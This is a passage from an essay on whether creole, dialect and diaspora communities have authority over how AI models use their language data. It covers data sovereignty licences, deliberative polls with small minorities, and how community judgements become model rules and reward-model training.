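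1. A community's speech and writing are an inheritance that its members made together.
2. Outsiders have taken recordings and texts from the community and profited from them, often after suppressing its language.
3. A community with such an inheritance and such a history has authority to control how others use it.
4. Authority over the data includes authority to say what a model trained on them should treat as harmful.

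The claim about a shared inheritance is true of most dialects and creoles. No individual invented African American English, and its speakers can call it their collective creation as fairly as any people can its own language. The claim about outsiders is also often true. Schools punished children for speaking creoles, and companies now collect creole text without asking.

The argument becomes doubtful when it moves from inheritance and injury to control. Māori would have authority over their tribal archives even if nobody had ever taken anything from them, because they would still be a people with its own institutions. Past exploitation therefore cannot be the source of that authority. It is a reason for repair, but it does not create a body that can grant or refuse permission on everyone's behalf.

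Someone who defends extending Indigenous data sovereignty to these communities can reasonably reply that people whom slave traders seized from many different nations could not bring their governments with them. If a community needs a prior polity to have authority over its data, those who lost their institutions through enslavement lose this authority too, so the people wronged most have the weakest claim. That is unjust, and it is a strong reason for governments and companies to help such communities build institutions now. But until those institutions exist, the reply does not settle whose signature on an agreement with a developer would bind the rest of the community.

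A community that speaks a creole can have a polity. The Saamaka of Suriname, who descend from Africans who escaped from plantations, speak a creole and made a treaty with the Dutch in 1762. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised their collective rights to land, though they are not indigenous to the region. A community living away from its homeland can have a polity too. Brown and colleagues list a data sovereignty network for Pacific peoples in New Zealand, many of whose families came from Samoa or Tonga. These cases suggest that the authority of Indigenous data sovereignty can extend to creole and diaspora communities that are also peoples, but they don't support extending it to speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, who belong to hundreds of peoples and use Pidgin to talk with members of other peoples.

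Without an organisation, it is also unclear who could hold a licence. Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, told the AI Now Institute (2026) that her colleagues often ask who owns a language and who can give them permission. In some places a chief or village headman has to approve a recording project, and in some, custom keeps women from taking part. She has seen younger people eager to record a language while their elders refused outright. Chair says a community's refusal has to be respected, but she doesn't know how to fill the gap this leaves when others still want the language digitised.

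Finally, a refusal has force only if the data are hard to get elsewhere. Te Hiku holds recordings that exist nowhere else. Pidgin is common on radio and social media and in films and song lyrics, and its speakers put it there because they wanted people to hear it. Someone who publishes a joke has not consented to everything a company might do with it. But even if every Pidgin broadcaster in Lagos withheld its archive, a developer could train a reasonable Pidgin model without those archives.

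### Gullah Geechee

The Gullah Geechee of the south-eastern United States come closer to meeting the conditions than most creole speakers. They descend from Africans enslaved on the Sea Islands and the nearby coast and speak an English-based creole. Their claim to land resembles an Indigenous one. In Brookings' *Empowering the Gullah/Geechee Economy* (2022), their chieftess, Queen Quet, says that Gullah Geechee culture cannot exist without the land and the water and could not survive elsewhere.

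The Gullah Geechee also have institutions. The National Wildlife Federation's *The Gullah/Geechee People Hold Their Ground* recounts that they enstooled Queen Quet, or installed her in a traditional office, in 2000. According to her website, her people selected and elected her, and she is the official spokesperson of the Gullah/Geechee Nation. The Nation's *This Land is Our Land* (2019) describes a "nation within a nation" whose head of state serves seven-year terms. If a good part of the people took part in choosing her, she has authorisation in Salkin's sense, and no spokesperson for Nigerian Pidgin has anything like it.

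But the United States does not recognise the Gullah Geechee as a tribe and has no treaty with them. In 2006 Congress created the Gullah Geechee Cultural Heritage Corridor along the same coast, managed by a separate commission whose first members were appointed by the US Secretary of the Interior. A developer could therefore approach either the Nation or the commission and say it had consulted the Gullah Geechee. The two are not necessarily opponents, since Queen Quet served on the commission, as Fordham Now's *Meet Queen Quet, Chieftess of the Gullah/Geechee Nation* notes. But they answer to different people, and neither could overrule the other if they disagreed about a model.

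Suppose a developer wants to train a speech recogniser on the recordings that the linguist Lorenzo Dow Turner made of Gullah speakers in the 1930s. The speakers are dead, and the recordings have long been in archives. The Nation's ties to the land give it no legal title to the recordings. But some of the speakers' descendants still live on the same islands, and the Nation has a better claim than the developer to say what would honour or demean them. If the Nation objected, the developer should stop at least until the commission and the families had also answered.

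Suppose the developer also asks whether its model may use the word "Geechee" in a joke. Other Americans long used the word to mock Black people from the coast for the way they talked, and many Gullah Geechee people now use it with pride. The chieftess, Queen Quet, can report how people on St. Helena Island hear it. She may know less about how it sounds to an islander's grandson in New York whose classmates still use it against him. Stieglitz (2020), in *Queen Quet of the Gullah/Geechee Fighting to Keep Alive a Cultural*, calls the Nation the political, cultural and spiritual home of a broad diaspora, but people can regard a place as home without having given its leaders a mandate to speak for them about insults. Harris (2026) reports in *Climate change, cultural activism motivate Gullah Geechee* that elders sent for Queen Quet to help keep the land, which is good evidence of a mandate about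 land.

### Two licences for African languages

African researchers have tried to adapt the Māori approach for languages whose speakers have no equivalent of the Treaty of Waitangi. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, responds to the complaint that ordinary open licences give a student in Nairobi and a multinational company the same rights to a set of recordings, when only the company has the computers to make much use of them.

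NOODL therefore has different terms for different users. People in Africa and other places that the World Bank does not class as high-income may use the data freely if they credit the source and share what they make on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider specifies, such as money, access to computers, training, or a part in developing the system. *NOODL* (Tarkowski, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the licence covered one dataset, of speech in Dholuo, which about 5 million people in Kenya speak. People who had helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops.

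That gave those who took part a real say, but they were the dataset's contributors rather than Dholuo speakers in general. The licence lets the provider decide what benefit to ask for. Its creators hope that communities will decide, but its text does not require this. Tarkowski adds that the arrangement needs a trusted institution to manage access and pursue violators, so the licence depends on the kind of body that many speech communities lack. The licence's lenient terms also cover China, although some of the largest AI companies are Chinese.

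Okorie and Omino, who designed NOODL, explain why a licence cannot create authority where there was none. They quote the judge in the English case *Thomas v Sorrell*, who held that a licence only makes lawful what would otherwise be unlawful. A licence therefore works only if someone already has a legal right to withhold permission. The makers of a set of recordings usually have that right through copyright or contract, but nobody has it over Dholuo or Pidgin as a whole.

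The Esethu Framework has a narrower aim. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) applied it to ten hours of speech in isiXhosa, an official language of South Africa, in *The Esethu Framework*. Researchers may use the recordings for free. Companies need a separate licence, which is free for African companies, and the proceeds must fund further recordings in isiXhosa or another African language. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in Africa, or if it operates abroad but its largest shareholding is African. The Lagos Pidgin speaker's daughter in Houston could therefore start a company and pay no fee if its largest shareholding were African, whereas NOODL would put her in the same class as Google because of her American address.

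Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 within a year, which looks far too optimistic. They assume that monthly fees start at 1 percent of the cost of creating the dataset and grow by 20 percent a quarter. Over a year, those fees would total about 16 percent of the original cost, enough for 1.6 more hours at the same price. Reinvesting the fees is still a sound principle and would give speakers some paid work, but it can't be expected to pay for a language's technology by itself.

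Both licences do more for collective benefit than for authority to control. Under Esethu, the people who compiled the dataset remain its stewards. The eight speakers were paid a fair rate for reading aloud, but that does not make them a governing body for isiXhosa, and Rajab and colleagues do not claim that it does.

### Looking for representative speakers

Zaghouani's twelve guidelines, from June 2026, are for people who use language models to help build dialect dictionaries and collections of text. Under one guideline, the dialect community should take part in setting the project's scope, setting the conditions for releasing the data and reviewing possible harms. Some dialects have advocacy groups that can do this. For dialects without one, Zaghouani suggests identifying "representative speakers" through sociolinguistic fieldwork.

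"Representative" can mean typical or authorised. Fieldwork is a good way to find typical speakers. A linguist who spends a year in Port Harcourt can learn how traders, students and grandmothers use *mumu*, and choose a few whose usage resembles that of their neighbours. Their interpretations of the word are a much better guide than those of whoever answers an advertisement. But a typical trader has no more right to consent for the others than an unusual one. If a company asks her to approve the release of everybody's recordings, it is treating her as authorised because her speech is typical, although no one gave her that authority.

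The guidelines are sensible when used for interpretation. They call for reviewers who differ in age, background and type of dialect, and they treat disagreement among reviewers as evidence of variation rather than error. For Arabic, Zaghouani proposes advisory boards with urban and rural members from several countries. Such a board could tell a developer that a phrase is friendly in Tunis and rude in Cairo. Zaghouani acknowledges that representatives may be hard to identify when speakers are dispersed but considers the problem solvable. Given enough time and money, that is right if representatives only need to be typical speakers. More fieldwork would not give them authority to speak for the community, though fieldworkers could ask people whom they would trust to decide.

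### Control over data and the authorship of norms

A community can have full control over its data without having decided how a model should behave. NaijaNLP, one of the African projects that Okorie and Omino describe, produced a list of hate-speech terms and released it under an open licence. The licence governs who may copy the list and whether they must credit its makers, but not which words belong on it. Someone had to decide that before the list could be licensed.

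Such decisions can easily pass unnoticed, as they did in the isiXhosa recordings. Some of the speakers read numbers in English, as many people now do. The team wanted to preserve forms that are becoming rarer, so it asked them to use isiXhosa numbers, aiming for at least half the dataset to contain them. This request set a norm about how people ought to speak, though it may well be a good policy and many isiXhosa speakers might agree with it. Fair pay, a community licence and local researchers did not settle what the norm should be, and a model trained on the recordings would learn it.

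Refusing access can make a model's behaviour worse. Erena Mikaere, the principal adviser on the Māori storage network, complains that large models already give answers in Māori, or about the Māori world, that are not always correct. Encryption keeps the elders' recordings out of those models, but the models are still trained on whatever else is available. Refusing access is therefore unlikely to correct their errors, though a tribe may reasonably accept this because privacy or sacredness matters more than accuracy for some recordings.

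A defender of the argument can answer that control over data gives a community bargaining power. Te Hiku could offer a developer part of its archive on condition that the model pass tests written by Māori speakers, including tests of insults. NOODL could work similarly, since a provider may ask for a part in developing the system as its benefit. Bargaining is the most promising way to turn control over data into a say over norms, and it works best where the data are scarce and the developer wants them badly. Pidgin broadcasters would have much less to bargain with.

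Bargaining power also doesn't settle who should write the tests. Te Hiku can take that question to its five tribes, whose members can dispute the answer at meetings and replace their trustees. The tribes have the authority to settle it because they are peoples with procedures for making decisions, and they would have that authority even if they owned no recordings. The iwi leaders' framework depends on the same procedures, because someone has to decide what counts as a stereotype before an agency can leave a system that stereotypes Māori. If a Pidgin radio station in Lagos licensed its archive on condition that no model use the word *mumu*, a developer that wanted the archive would have to comply, but the developer would learn only what the station thinks of the word.

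## Deliberative polling with a small or uncounted population

To find out what Pidgin speakers in general think of *mumu*, and not just one radio station, the company in Lagos could survey a few hundred speakers chosen at random, so that the company doesn't decide who answers. But few people have considered what a bank's filter should block, and many would give the first answer that came to mind. A deliberative poll tries to get answers that are both representative and considered. The organisers survey a random sample, let the participants study and discuss the issue, and then survey them again.

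### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have since used it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, and Fishkin directed or advised every poll.

A deliberative poll begins with a survey of a random sample. The organisers then invite the respondents to a meeting, usually over a weekend, and send them briefing materials meant to be balanced. At the meeting, people talk in small groups, where a trained moderator gives everyone a chance to speak. The groups draw up questions for a panel of experts and politicians who disagree with one another. At the end, the participants answer the first survey again.

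People may also change their minds because of the news, or because the first survey set them thinking. Some polls therefore have a control group, whose members answer both surveys but don't attend. The organisers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change:

$$\text{effect} = (P_2 - P_1) - (C_2 - C_1)$$

Here $P$ is the participants' average answer, $C$ is the control group's, and the numbers stand for the first and second surveys.

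Subtracting the control group's change can make a large difference. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a poll about chatbots that Meta, the owner of Facebook, held in 2023. One proposal was to make chatbots as humanlike as possible even if users did not know. German participants' support fell by 0.69 points on a ten-point scale, but the control group's fell by 0.50, so the discussions account for only about 0.19.

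### What the public would think

Fishkin claims that a deliberative poll's results represent the conclusions the public would reach if people had the opportunity to become better informed and more engaged. People normally have little reason to study an issue, because one person's opinion hardly affects the outcome. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. It applies to filters, which almost nobody in Lagos has any reason to read about.

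If the claim is right, the company can tell a customer who dislikes its rule that people like her considered the question carefully and favoured the rule. It could not say this if it had relied on the linguist or the comedian, because it picked them itself. But the claim holds only if the people who attend resemble those who stay at home, the briefing is fair, and participants change their minds because of what they learn rather than to fit in. Even then, the company would have good evidence of what speakers think but would not have their authorisation.

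The first survey is better evidence of what *mumu* means now, because people who have spent a weekend discussing the word may no longer hear it as their neighbours do, and their neighbours will be the ones using the assistant. The second survey is more useful for choices with drawbacks that people had not thought about before the discussion, such as a stricter filter that stops more abuse but also blocks more jokes.

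### Six people in a sample of 400

Suppose that speakers of a creole make up 1.5 percent of a country's population. A national sample of 400 would contain about six of them. The usual margin of error for a percentage is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of people surveyed, $p$ is the share who give a certain answer, and $d$ is the design effect, which is 1 for a simple random sample and higher for less efficient ways of recruiting. If pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95 percent of the results would fall within $m$ of the true figure.

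If three of the six creole speakers object to a joke, the margin of error is 40 points, so the share of all creole speakers who object could be anywhere from about one in ten to nine in ten. The organisers might also get two creole speakers or fewer, which would happen about once in 16 polls. And if they divided the 400 participants into groups of 15, at least 20 of the 27 or so groups would have no creole speaker.

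A separate sample of 100 creole speakers brings the margin down to about 10 points. If the organisers recruit people through their personal networks and this doubles the variance ($d = 2$), the margin rises to about 14 points. Except in very small communities, the total number of speakers has almost no effect on the margin, so a sample of 100 is about as precise for a community of 50,000 as for one of 100 million.

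For the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law in October 2025. Colorado has less than 2 percent of the country's population, so the national sample alone would have included only three or four Coloradans. The margin of error for the 52 Coloradans is about 14 percentage points.

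The organisers have to report the creole speakers' sample separately from the national one. If they merged the two and weighted each group by its share of the population, the 100 creole speakers would again count for 1.5 percent of the result. How much their view should count is a question about standing, which can't be settled by a weighting formula.

The same problem then arises for smaller groups within the sample. If five of the 100 creole speakers are gay, the margin of error for gay creole speakers is 44 points, so the poll provides almost no information about how they hear a joke about gay men.

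### When no census lists the group

To draw a random sample, pollsters need a sampling frame, which is a list of the population or a procedure that gives each member a known chance of selection. Nobody has a list of Pidgin speakers, but there may be 100 million of them, so a random sample of Nigerians would include many. Once the organisers had decided who qualifies as a member of the speech community, interviewers could identify members with a few questions.

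Recruiting participants is much harder when the group is both uncounted and small. To find 100 people from a group that is 1.5 percent of the population, interviewers would have to question about 6,700 people. If only one in five of those they found agreed to attend, they would need more than 33,000 interviews to get 100 participants.

A cheaper way is to sample places and times. Organisers list the markets, churches and bus stations where members of the group gather, choose some at random, and approach every tenth person there. This misses people who seldom go out. A company could also use its records to invite a random selection of customers who write to it in Pidgin, but it would miss those who had switched to English or stopped using the assistant.

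The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn proposed another method, respondent-driven sampling, in 1997. The organisers start with a few members of the group and give each of them two or three coupons to pass on to other members, who then get coupons of their own to pass on. After several rounds, the sample depends less on the people who began it. Someone who knows many members is more likely to receive a coupon, so the organisers ask each participant how many members she knows and give less weight to those who know the most.

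This works badly if the community consists of circles that don't know one another. The woman from Lagos who now lives in Houston would probably pass her coupons to other emigrants of her age, and her daughter might not know anybody to give one to. The assumption that the method only doubles the variance may also be too optimistic. Sharad Goel and Matthew Salganik found in 2010 that the method was substantially less accurate than researchers generally acknowledged. If it multiplied the variance by five, a sample of 100 people would have a margin of error of 22 points.

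Correcting the sample afterwards is also a problem. The polling company YouGov adjusted the samples for Meta's 2023 poll to match each country's population by age, gender and education, but nobody knows these proportions for an uncounted community. A few questions about language in a large national survey could supply a rough estimate, and they would be worth paying for even if the survey found too few community members to hold a poll.

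No single method fixes all this. The organisers could recruit half the participants through places and half through networks, and publish the results side by side. If large majorities of both halves say that a bank's assistant should not tease customers, the company can be fairly confident, because the two recruitment methods leave out different people.

### Reconciliation in Australia

Deliberative polls have twice dealt with a small minority's relations with the majority. In February 2001 about 390 people met for three days in Canberra to discuss reconciliation between Indigenous and other Australians. According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, 46 of them were Indigenous. A proportional sample would have included about ten. For six months beforehand, advisers had visited remote Indigenous communities to ask which issues mattered to them, and used the answers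 in preparing the briefing materials.

The share of participants who considered reconciliation an important issue rose from 31 to 63 percent, and support for a formal government apology rose from 46 to 70 percent. The government did not apologise until 2008, and nobody has shown that the poll contributed much to that decision.

The organisers also ran an experiment within the poll, randomly assigning about half of the non-Indigenous participants to small groups with Indigenous members and the rest to groups without any. *Intergroup Contact in Deliberative Contexts* (Kim, Fishkin and Luskin, 2018) reports that, after adjusting for earlier opinions, non-Indigenous participants in the mixed groups were 8 points more supportive, on a 100-point scale, of formally acknowledging past wrongs than those in the other groups. Support for teaching Aboriginal history in schools and for government assistance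 did not differ significantly, possibly because it was high in both kinds of group.

People in the mixed groups also saw Aboriginal people as more disadvantaged, and people who saw more disadvantage gave more support to all three policies. Factual knowledge, measured with three quiz questions, made no difference to support. This fits the organisers' explanation that participants had heard first-hand stories of disadvantage. These results are decent evidence that majority participants learn something from minority members that a briefing paper does not teach them.

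But Kim and colleagues studied only the majority, so their results do not show what the meetings were like for the Indigenous participants. Participedia describes one exchange in which a government minister explained that the government had not apologised because it did not feel responsible for what others had done years before. An Aboriginal man asked why the government wouldn't face its demons, and the moderator silenced him for speaking out of turn. The moderator may have applied the same rule to everybody, but this man had more reason than most to be angry.

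### Roma policy in Bulgaria

In April 2007, 255 Bulgarians spent a weekend discussing housing, schools and crime among the Roma. *Deliberating in Deep Divisions* (Siu, Fishkin and Giles, 2014) reports that about a tenth of the participants were Roma, twice their share of the population. That is roughly 25 people across 17 small groups.

Participants as a whole became more favourable to integration. The share who wanted Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 45 to 21 percent, and the share who wanted more Roma police officers rose from 32 to 56 percent. But agreement that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and diseases that affect everyone" also rose, from 60 to 69 percent.

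Kim and colleagues also analysed this poll. Non-Roma participants whose small group included Roma were 10 points more supportive of government help with housing than those in groups without Roma. This is weaker evidence than the Australian result because only 41 people were in groups without Roma. At about 15 people per group, that is roughly three groups, so a single persuasive moderator could have produced part of the difference.

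The Roma participants' opinions moved in the opposite direction from everybody else's. Before the weekend, 92 percent of them strongly disagreed that the government should surround the ghettos with walls, and afterwards 55 percent did. The share who rejected the idea that Roma commit crimes because it is "in their nature" fell from 75 to 43 percent. Siu and colleagues say they do not know why.

Chance explains part of these changes, but they are larger than the margin of error for 25 people, which is about 20 points. The Roma participants may also have become less inclined to give extreme answers of any kind. Their rating of Germans, whom the poll was not about, fell by 2.1 points out of 10, more than their rating of Roma did. That cannot be the whole explanation either, because their average position on a group of school policies that the researchers classed as anti-Roma moved from mild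 opposition to mild support.

The Roma participants may have learned something about crime and schooling that changed their minds, or, with one or two Roma in a typical group, they may have started to repeat what the others were saying. They rated the session with politicians 4.6 out of 10, compared with 7.1 from the Bulgarians, and were slightly more likely than the Bulgarians to say that moderators had pushed their own views.

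On Fishkin's account of what a deliberative poll measures, the second survey shows what Roma would think about themselves if they were well informed. But if the Roma participants were giving way to the majority, it shows the effect of being outnumbered for a weekend. A developer that used only the second survey to decide how a model should write about Roma could then train the model on the majority's prejudice while believing that Roma had endorsed it.

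### Meta's forums

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Meta has used Fishkin's method the most, in the Community Forums it runs with Stanford. One forum, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, involved more than 6,300 people from 32 countries.

The 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta chose the countries. Each country's participants met separately by video and spoke Portuguese, German, Spanish or English. They came from YouGov's panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys, so the sample was not strictly random. Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed took part.

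Chang and colleagues say that, after weighting, the results generalise to the four populations. That is doubtful for a forum about chatbots, because 60 percent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, more than three times the share the Pew Research Center found among American adults that summer.

Some of the 38 proposals were about offence. After the discussions, participants in all four countries favoured chatbots that are inoffensive by default, with average support between 6.6 and 7.7 out of 10. They were less sure about an assistant that might say things "some people might find offensive". Compared with a control group, the discussions seem to have lowered support for this by about 0.4 points in Brazil. In the United States, the same comparison gives an increase of 0.4 points, because support fell further in the control group than among the participants.

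These answers would not help the company in Lagos much, because the proposals did not specify who might be offended or in what language. Another result is more relevant to minorities within a community. Participants in every country gave more support to chatbots that draw on national organisations' views "unless" those views marginalise some groups than to chatbots that draw on them even if they do. In Germany, average support was 7.0 for the first kind and 4.3 for the second.

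Nigerians took part in the next forum, in October 2024, along with people from India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* gives the total as 887. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that all the discussions were in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, so none were in Pidgin, Hausa or isiXhosa. A Nigerian trader who speaks Pidgin all day but is shy of speaking English to strangers would have been at a disadvantage, if she had come at all. Participants preferred AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) adapted to a culture or region over standardised ones, but the organisers did not hear from people who could take part only in another language.

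### The industry-wide forum

In November 2025 Stanford brought Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal together for a forum on AI agents. The sample was 503 people from the United States and India. When they announced the results, neither Stanford nor Meta named the languages participants used. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* lists academics and non-profit organisations that checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, and reports that a 2026 forum would include more companies and a wider range of topics.

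In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants in both countries again favoured culturally adapted agents, and wanted them to adapt by asking users rather than guessing from their location or language. This finding is useful for dialect speakers, because a woman who writes in Pidgin may not want the assistant to assume she would enjoy being called *mumu*. But asking works only for settings that can differ for each user, so it doesn't help with the shared filter.

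### What the companies had to do with the results

None of the companies' announcements commits them to follow the participants' conclusions. Meta wrote in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) that the resulting principles "could then help inform our systems". It still uses the word "inform" in its general account of the forums, where it also credits the forum on harassment with a direct role in one change. That change was the addition of mute assist, a tool based on automatic speech detection for people who build public spaces in Meta's virtual worlds.

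Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that after the 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it acts on results, and Stanford planned to call past participants to tell them what had happened. These are improvements, because people can criticise a company for ignoring them only if they know it has. The companies in the industry-wide forum agreed that its findings would be public. One of that forum's stated purposes, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, was to "improve product market fit".

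A company could promise to answer each recommendation publicly by a certain date and give reasons for any it rejects, though it cannot sensibly promise to do whatever 500 people recommend. This commitment would give participants standing to testify and complain, but not to decide. Turning accepted recommendations into rules and training data is a separate problem.

### Who writes the questions

The sponsor's control over the agenda is a more serious objection than the lack of a binding promise. Participants can question the experts, but they give their final opinion on proposals that somebody else has written. Meta considers a topic suitable for a forum if it is significant, difficult and broad, and a broad topic must affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". A question about one word in one creole would not qualify, even though it might matter more to the people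 concerned than anything on the agenda.

The Bulgarian poll shows how survey wording can build in assumptions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® on Policies toward the Roma in Bulgaria* describes the Roma's situation as one of the most serious problems of the country's transition, increasingly affecting the whole of society. Agreement that Roma children avoid school because they don't know enough Bulgarian language and culture rose from 38 to 59 percent. None of the survey's questions about schools covered whether any teachers should know Romani. However fair the discussion was, participants could not register the view that the problem was the schools' language rather than the children's.

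Outside reviewers can catch factual errors and one-sided arguments, but they may not notice that a question is missing. The Australian organisers did better by sending advisers to Indigenous communities before writing the briefing. A more radical remedy is to take the agenda away from the companies. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly on frontier AI that is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. An assembly that represented all of humanity would have the problem of the six people in 400 many times over, but a small community could apply the same idea by having a university or foundation commission its poll.

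### Speaking and reading in the standard language

Briefing papers are usually formal documents in the standard language. If the organisers send Pidgin speakers twenty pages of English about Pidgin, those with the most schooling will arrive best prepared, and some of them will have been taught at school that Pidgin is broken English. Translating the papers into Pidgin means choosing between the BBC's spelling and others. Recordings avoid that choice and also suit people who don't read much. Meta's 2023 forum provided its materials as videos.

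Majority speakers also have an advantage in the discussion itself. People who are used to speaking the standard language in public tend to talk more, and others may take them more seriously. An AAE speaker in a group of strangers will often switch to standard English, and the group then discusses AAE without hearing her speak it.

Stanford's video platform counters some of this. It manages the speaking queue, prompts people who haven't spoken, and intervenes if someone is uncivil. But programs that detect emotion have often mistaken AAE banter for anger. If the platform makes similar mistakes, it could interrupt two Pidgin speakers for teasing each other while they explain to the group what *mumu* means.

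Money can solve part of the language problem. In 2009, organisers of a poll brought together people from all 27 European Union countries to deliberate in 21 languages. Adding Pidgin sessions to a Nigerian forum would be easy by comparison.

### Members among themselves first

Many of these difficulties would be smaller if members of the speech community first met on their own. They could speak their own variety without first having to explain it. They could also compare experiences, as standpoint theorists recommend, and a man who thought only he minded the assistant's English replies might learn that half the group did.

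In a 2009 article, Christopher Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond gave "two cheers" for this kind of meeting, which they called enclave deliberation among the disempowered. They withheld the third cheer because people who already lean the same way tend to adopt more extreme views when they talk only to each other, a danger the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had described.

That danger is smaller for *mumu* than it may seem. A random sample of Pidgin speakers would disagree about the word even though they share a language, so participants would have people to argue with. The danger is larger for the joke about gay men, which most participants might find harmless. Gay speakers could have their own session first, but Nigerian law punishes taking part in gay organisations with up to ten years in prison, and a list of participants would be dangerous. The organisers would do better to collect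 anonymous accounts and have an actor record them for everyone to hear. They should also keep each participant's survey answers secret from the others.

Members who met only among themselves would also miss information they need. An engineer can tell them that the filter cannot distinguish a friend's *mumu* from a stranger's, and other customers can say what they would lose under a stricter filter. So the members should meet alone first and then in a mixed meeting, with a survey after each. They should also be able to add their own proposals before the mixed meeting.

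If their opinions stayed the same in the mixed meeting, the company could rely on them with more confidence. If they changed, it would still have to find out whether new information or pressure had changed them. Exit interviews would help, as would an experiment that nobody ran in Bulgaria. The organisers could randomly send half of a sample of 100 members to a members' meeting first and the other half straight to the mixed one. If the second half moved much further towards the majority's view, being outnumbered would be a likely cause. With 50 people in each half, a difference of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance, but Roma participants' opposition to the walls fell by 37 points.

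## Turning a community's judgement into rules and training data

Suppose 70 of 100 Pidgin speakers polled agree that friends may call each other *mumu*, but that a bank's assistant should not call a customer *mumu* unless she has already been joking with it that way. The other 30 think a machine should never use the word. The company in Lagos now has a short paragraph and a vote count, which its engineers have to get into a model. They could write a rule, hire speakers to compare answers, train a reward model that takes account of the variety, write tests, or have the assistant look up the speakers' rules as it replies. Each method requires putting the judgement in a different form, and some of it is lost each time.

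### A clause in the written rules

OpenAI wants each rule in its Model Spec to be specific enough that one person can write an answer to a realistic request and another can tell whether it clearly follows or breaks the rule. A rule such as "Treat Pidgin speakers with respect" would fail this standard. To meet it, OpenAI says, the Model Spec illustrates its rules with short examples, usually an acceptable answer and an unacceptable one.

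OpenAI's October 2025 rules had a clause about accents that meets this standard. The model should speak in any accent a user asks for, without exaggeration or stereotype. If someone wants cloud computing explained in a Mexican accent, the model should give an ordinary explanation in a realistic accent. It breaks the rule if it refuses or if it compares the cloud to a tortilla factory.

A clause about *mumu* would also need examples, and the useful ones are difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many examples in the October 2026 version have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in such cases. One difficult case might be a customer who calls herself a *mumu* after forgetting her password. If the 100 speakers never discussed that, whoever writes the example decides it for them. The clause also leaves out the view of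 the 30 dissenters, since it can state only one rule.

A developer can delete a clause quickly, and OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance in October 2026. But the company says that training can lag behind the text, so a model may keep following a deleted rule. Anyone may also reuse the 2025 version, which OpenAI dedicated to the public domain, so speakers who regretted contributing a clause could not withdraw it. Te Hiku Media, by contrast, controls even the wording of its licence.

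Developers can also train a model partly with written rules. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and a second model scores answers against the same principles. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, prefer this method for communities because it makes the choice of values visible. If a model lets a caste slur through, one can check whether it misinterpreted the word or interpreted it correctly but failed to apply the rule.

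Being able to read a rule is a real advantage, but readers can't tell from the rule who helped write it. Mukherjee and Mathew acknowledge that authoritarian governments could use community constitutions to enforce conformity. A Nigerian ministry could write "the Pidgin speakers' rule" on jokes about gay men, and it would look much the same as one that gay speakers had helped write.

### Comparisons by annotators

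An annotator who compares two answers can only choose A or B. If her choice depends on, for example, who started the teasing in a conversation, she can show this only if the developer gives her conversations that differ in that respect. She also cannot express how much she minds an answer. The developer then combines her choice with everyone else's, and if her group is small, her choice has almost no effect on the result.

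Suppose Pidgin speakers make up 2 percent of a pool of annotators. They prefer answer A 90 percent of the time, and everybody else prefers it 30 percent of the time. If all of them do the same number of comparisons, total support for A is

$$0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.3 = 0.312$$

The reward model's scores for the two answers then differ by the logarithm of the votes for A divided by the votes for B:

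$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.312}{0.688} \approx -0.79$$

The model learns that B is better. The Pidgin speakers could not have prevented this by agreeing more strongly, because if all of them had chosen A every time, support would have risen only to 31.4 percent. Their share of the total weight matters far more:

| Pidgin speakers' share of the weight | Support for A | Score gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
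| 2% | 31.2% | −0.79 |
| 10% | 36% | −0.58 |
| One third | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

Pidgin speakers need a third of the total weight to reach a tie. If they make up 2 percent of the annotators, each of them would have to count 24.5 times as much as each of the others. A developer can set such weights easily, but choosing the number again raises the question of standing.

Further training can shrink the minority's share again. When developers train the main model on these scores, they usually penalise it for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case the result is

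$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability of each answer before this training and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the two answers started out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, the model gives A 31 percent of the time, in line with the votes. With a weaker penalty of 0.1, it gives A about once in 2,700 answers. So nearly a third of the votes can become almost none of the behaviour.

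An annotator who changes her mind can ask the developer to delete her choices from the dataset. Deleting them has no effect on a model already trained on them, because thousands of people's choices have jointly shaped its parameters. The developer would have to retrain the model without her choices, and removing 2 percent of the pool would produce a model that behaves almost exactly like the old one.

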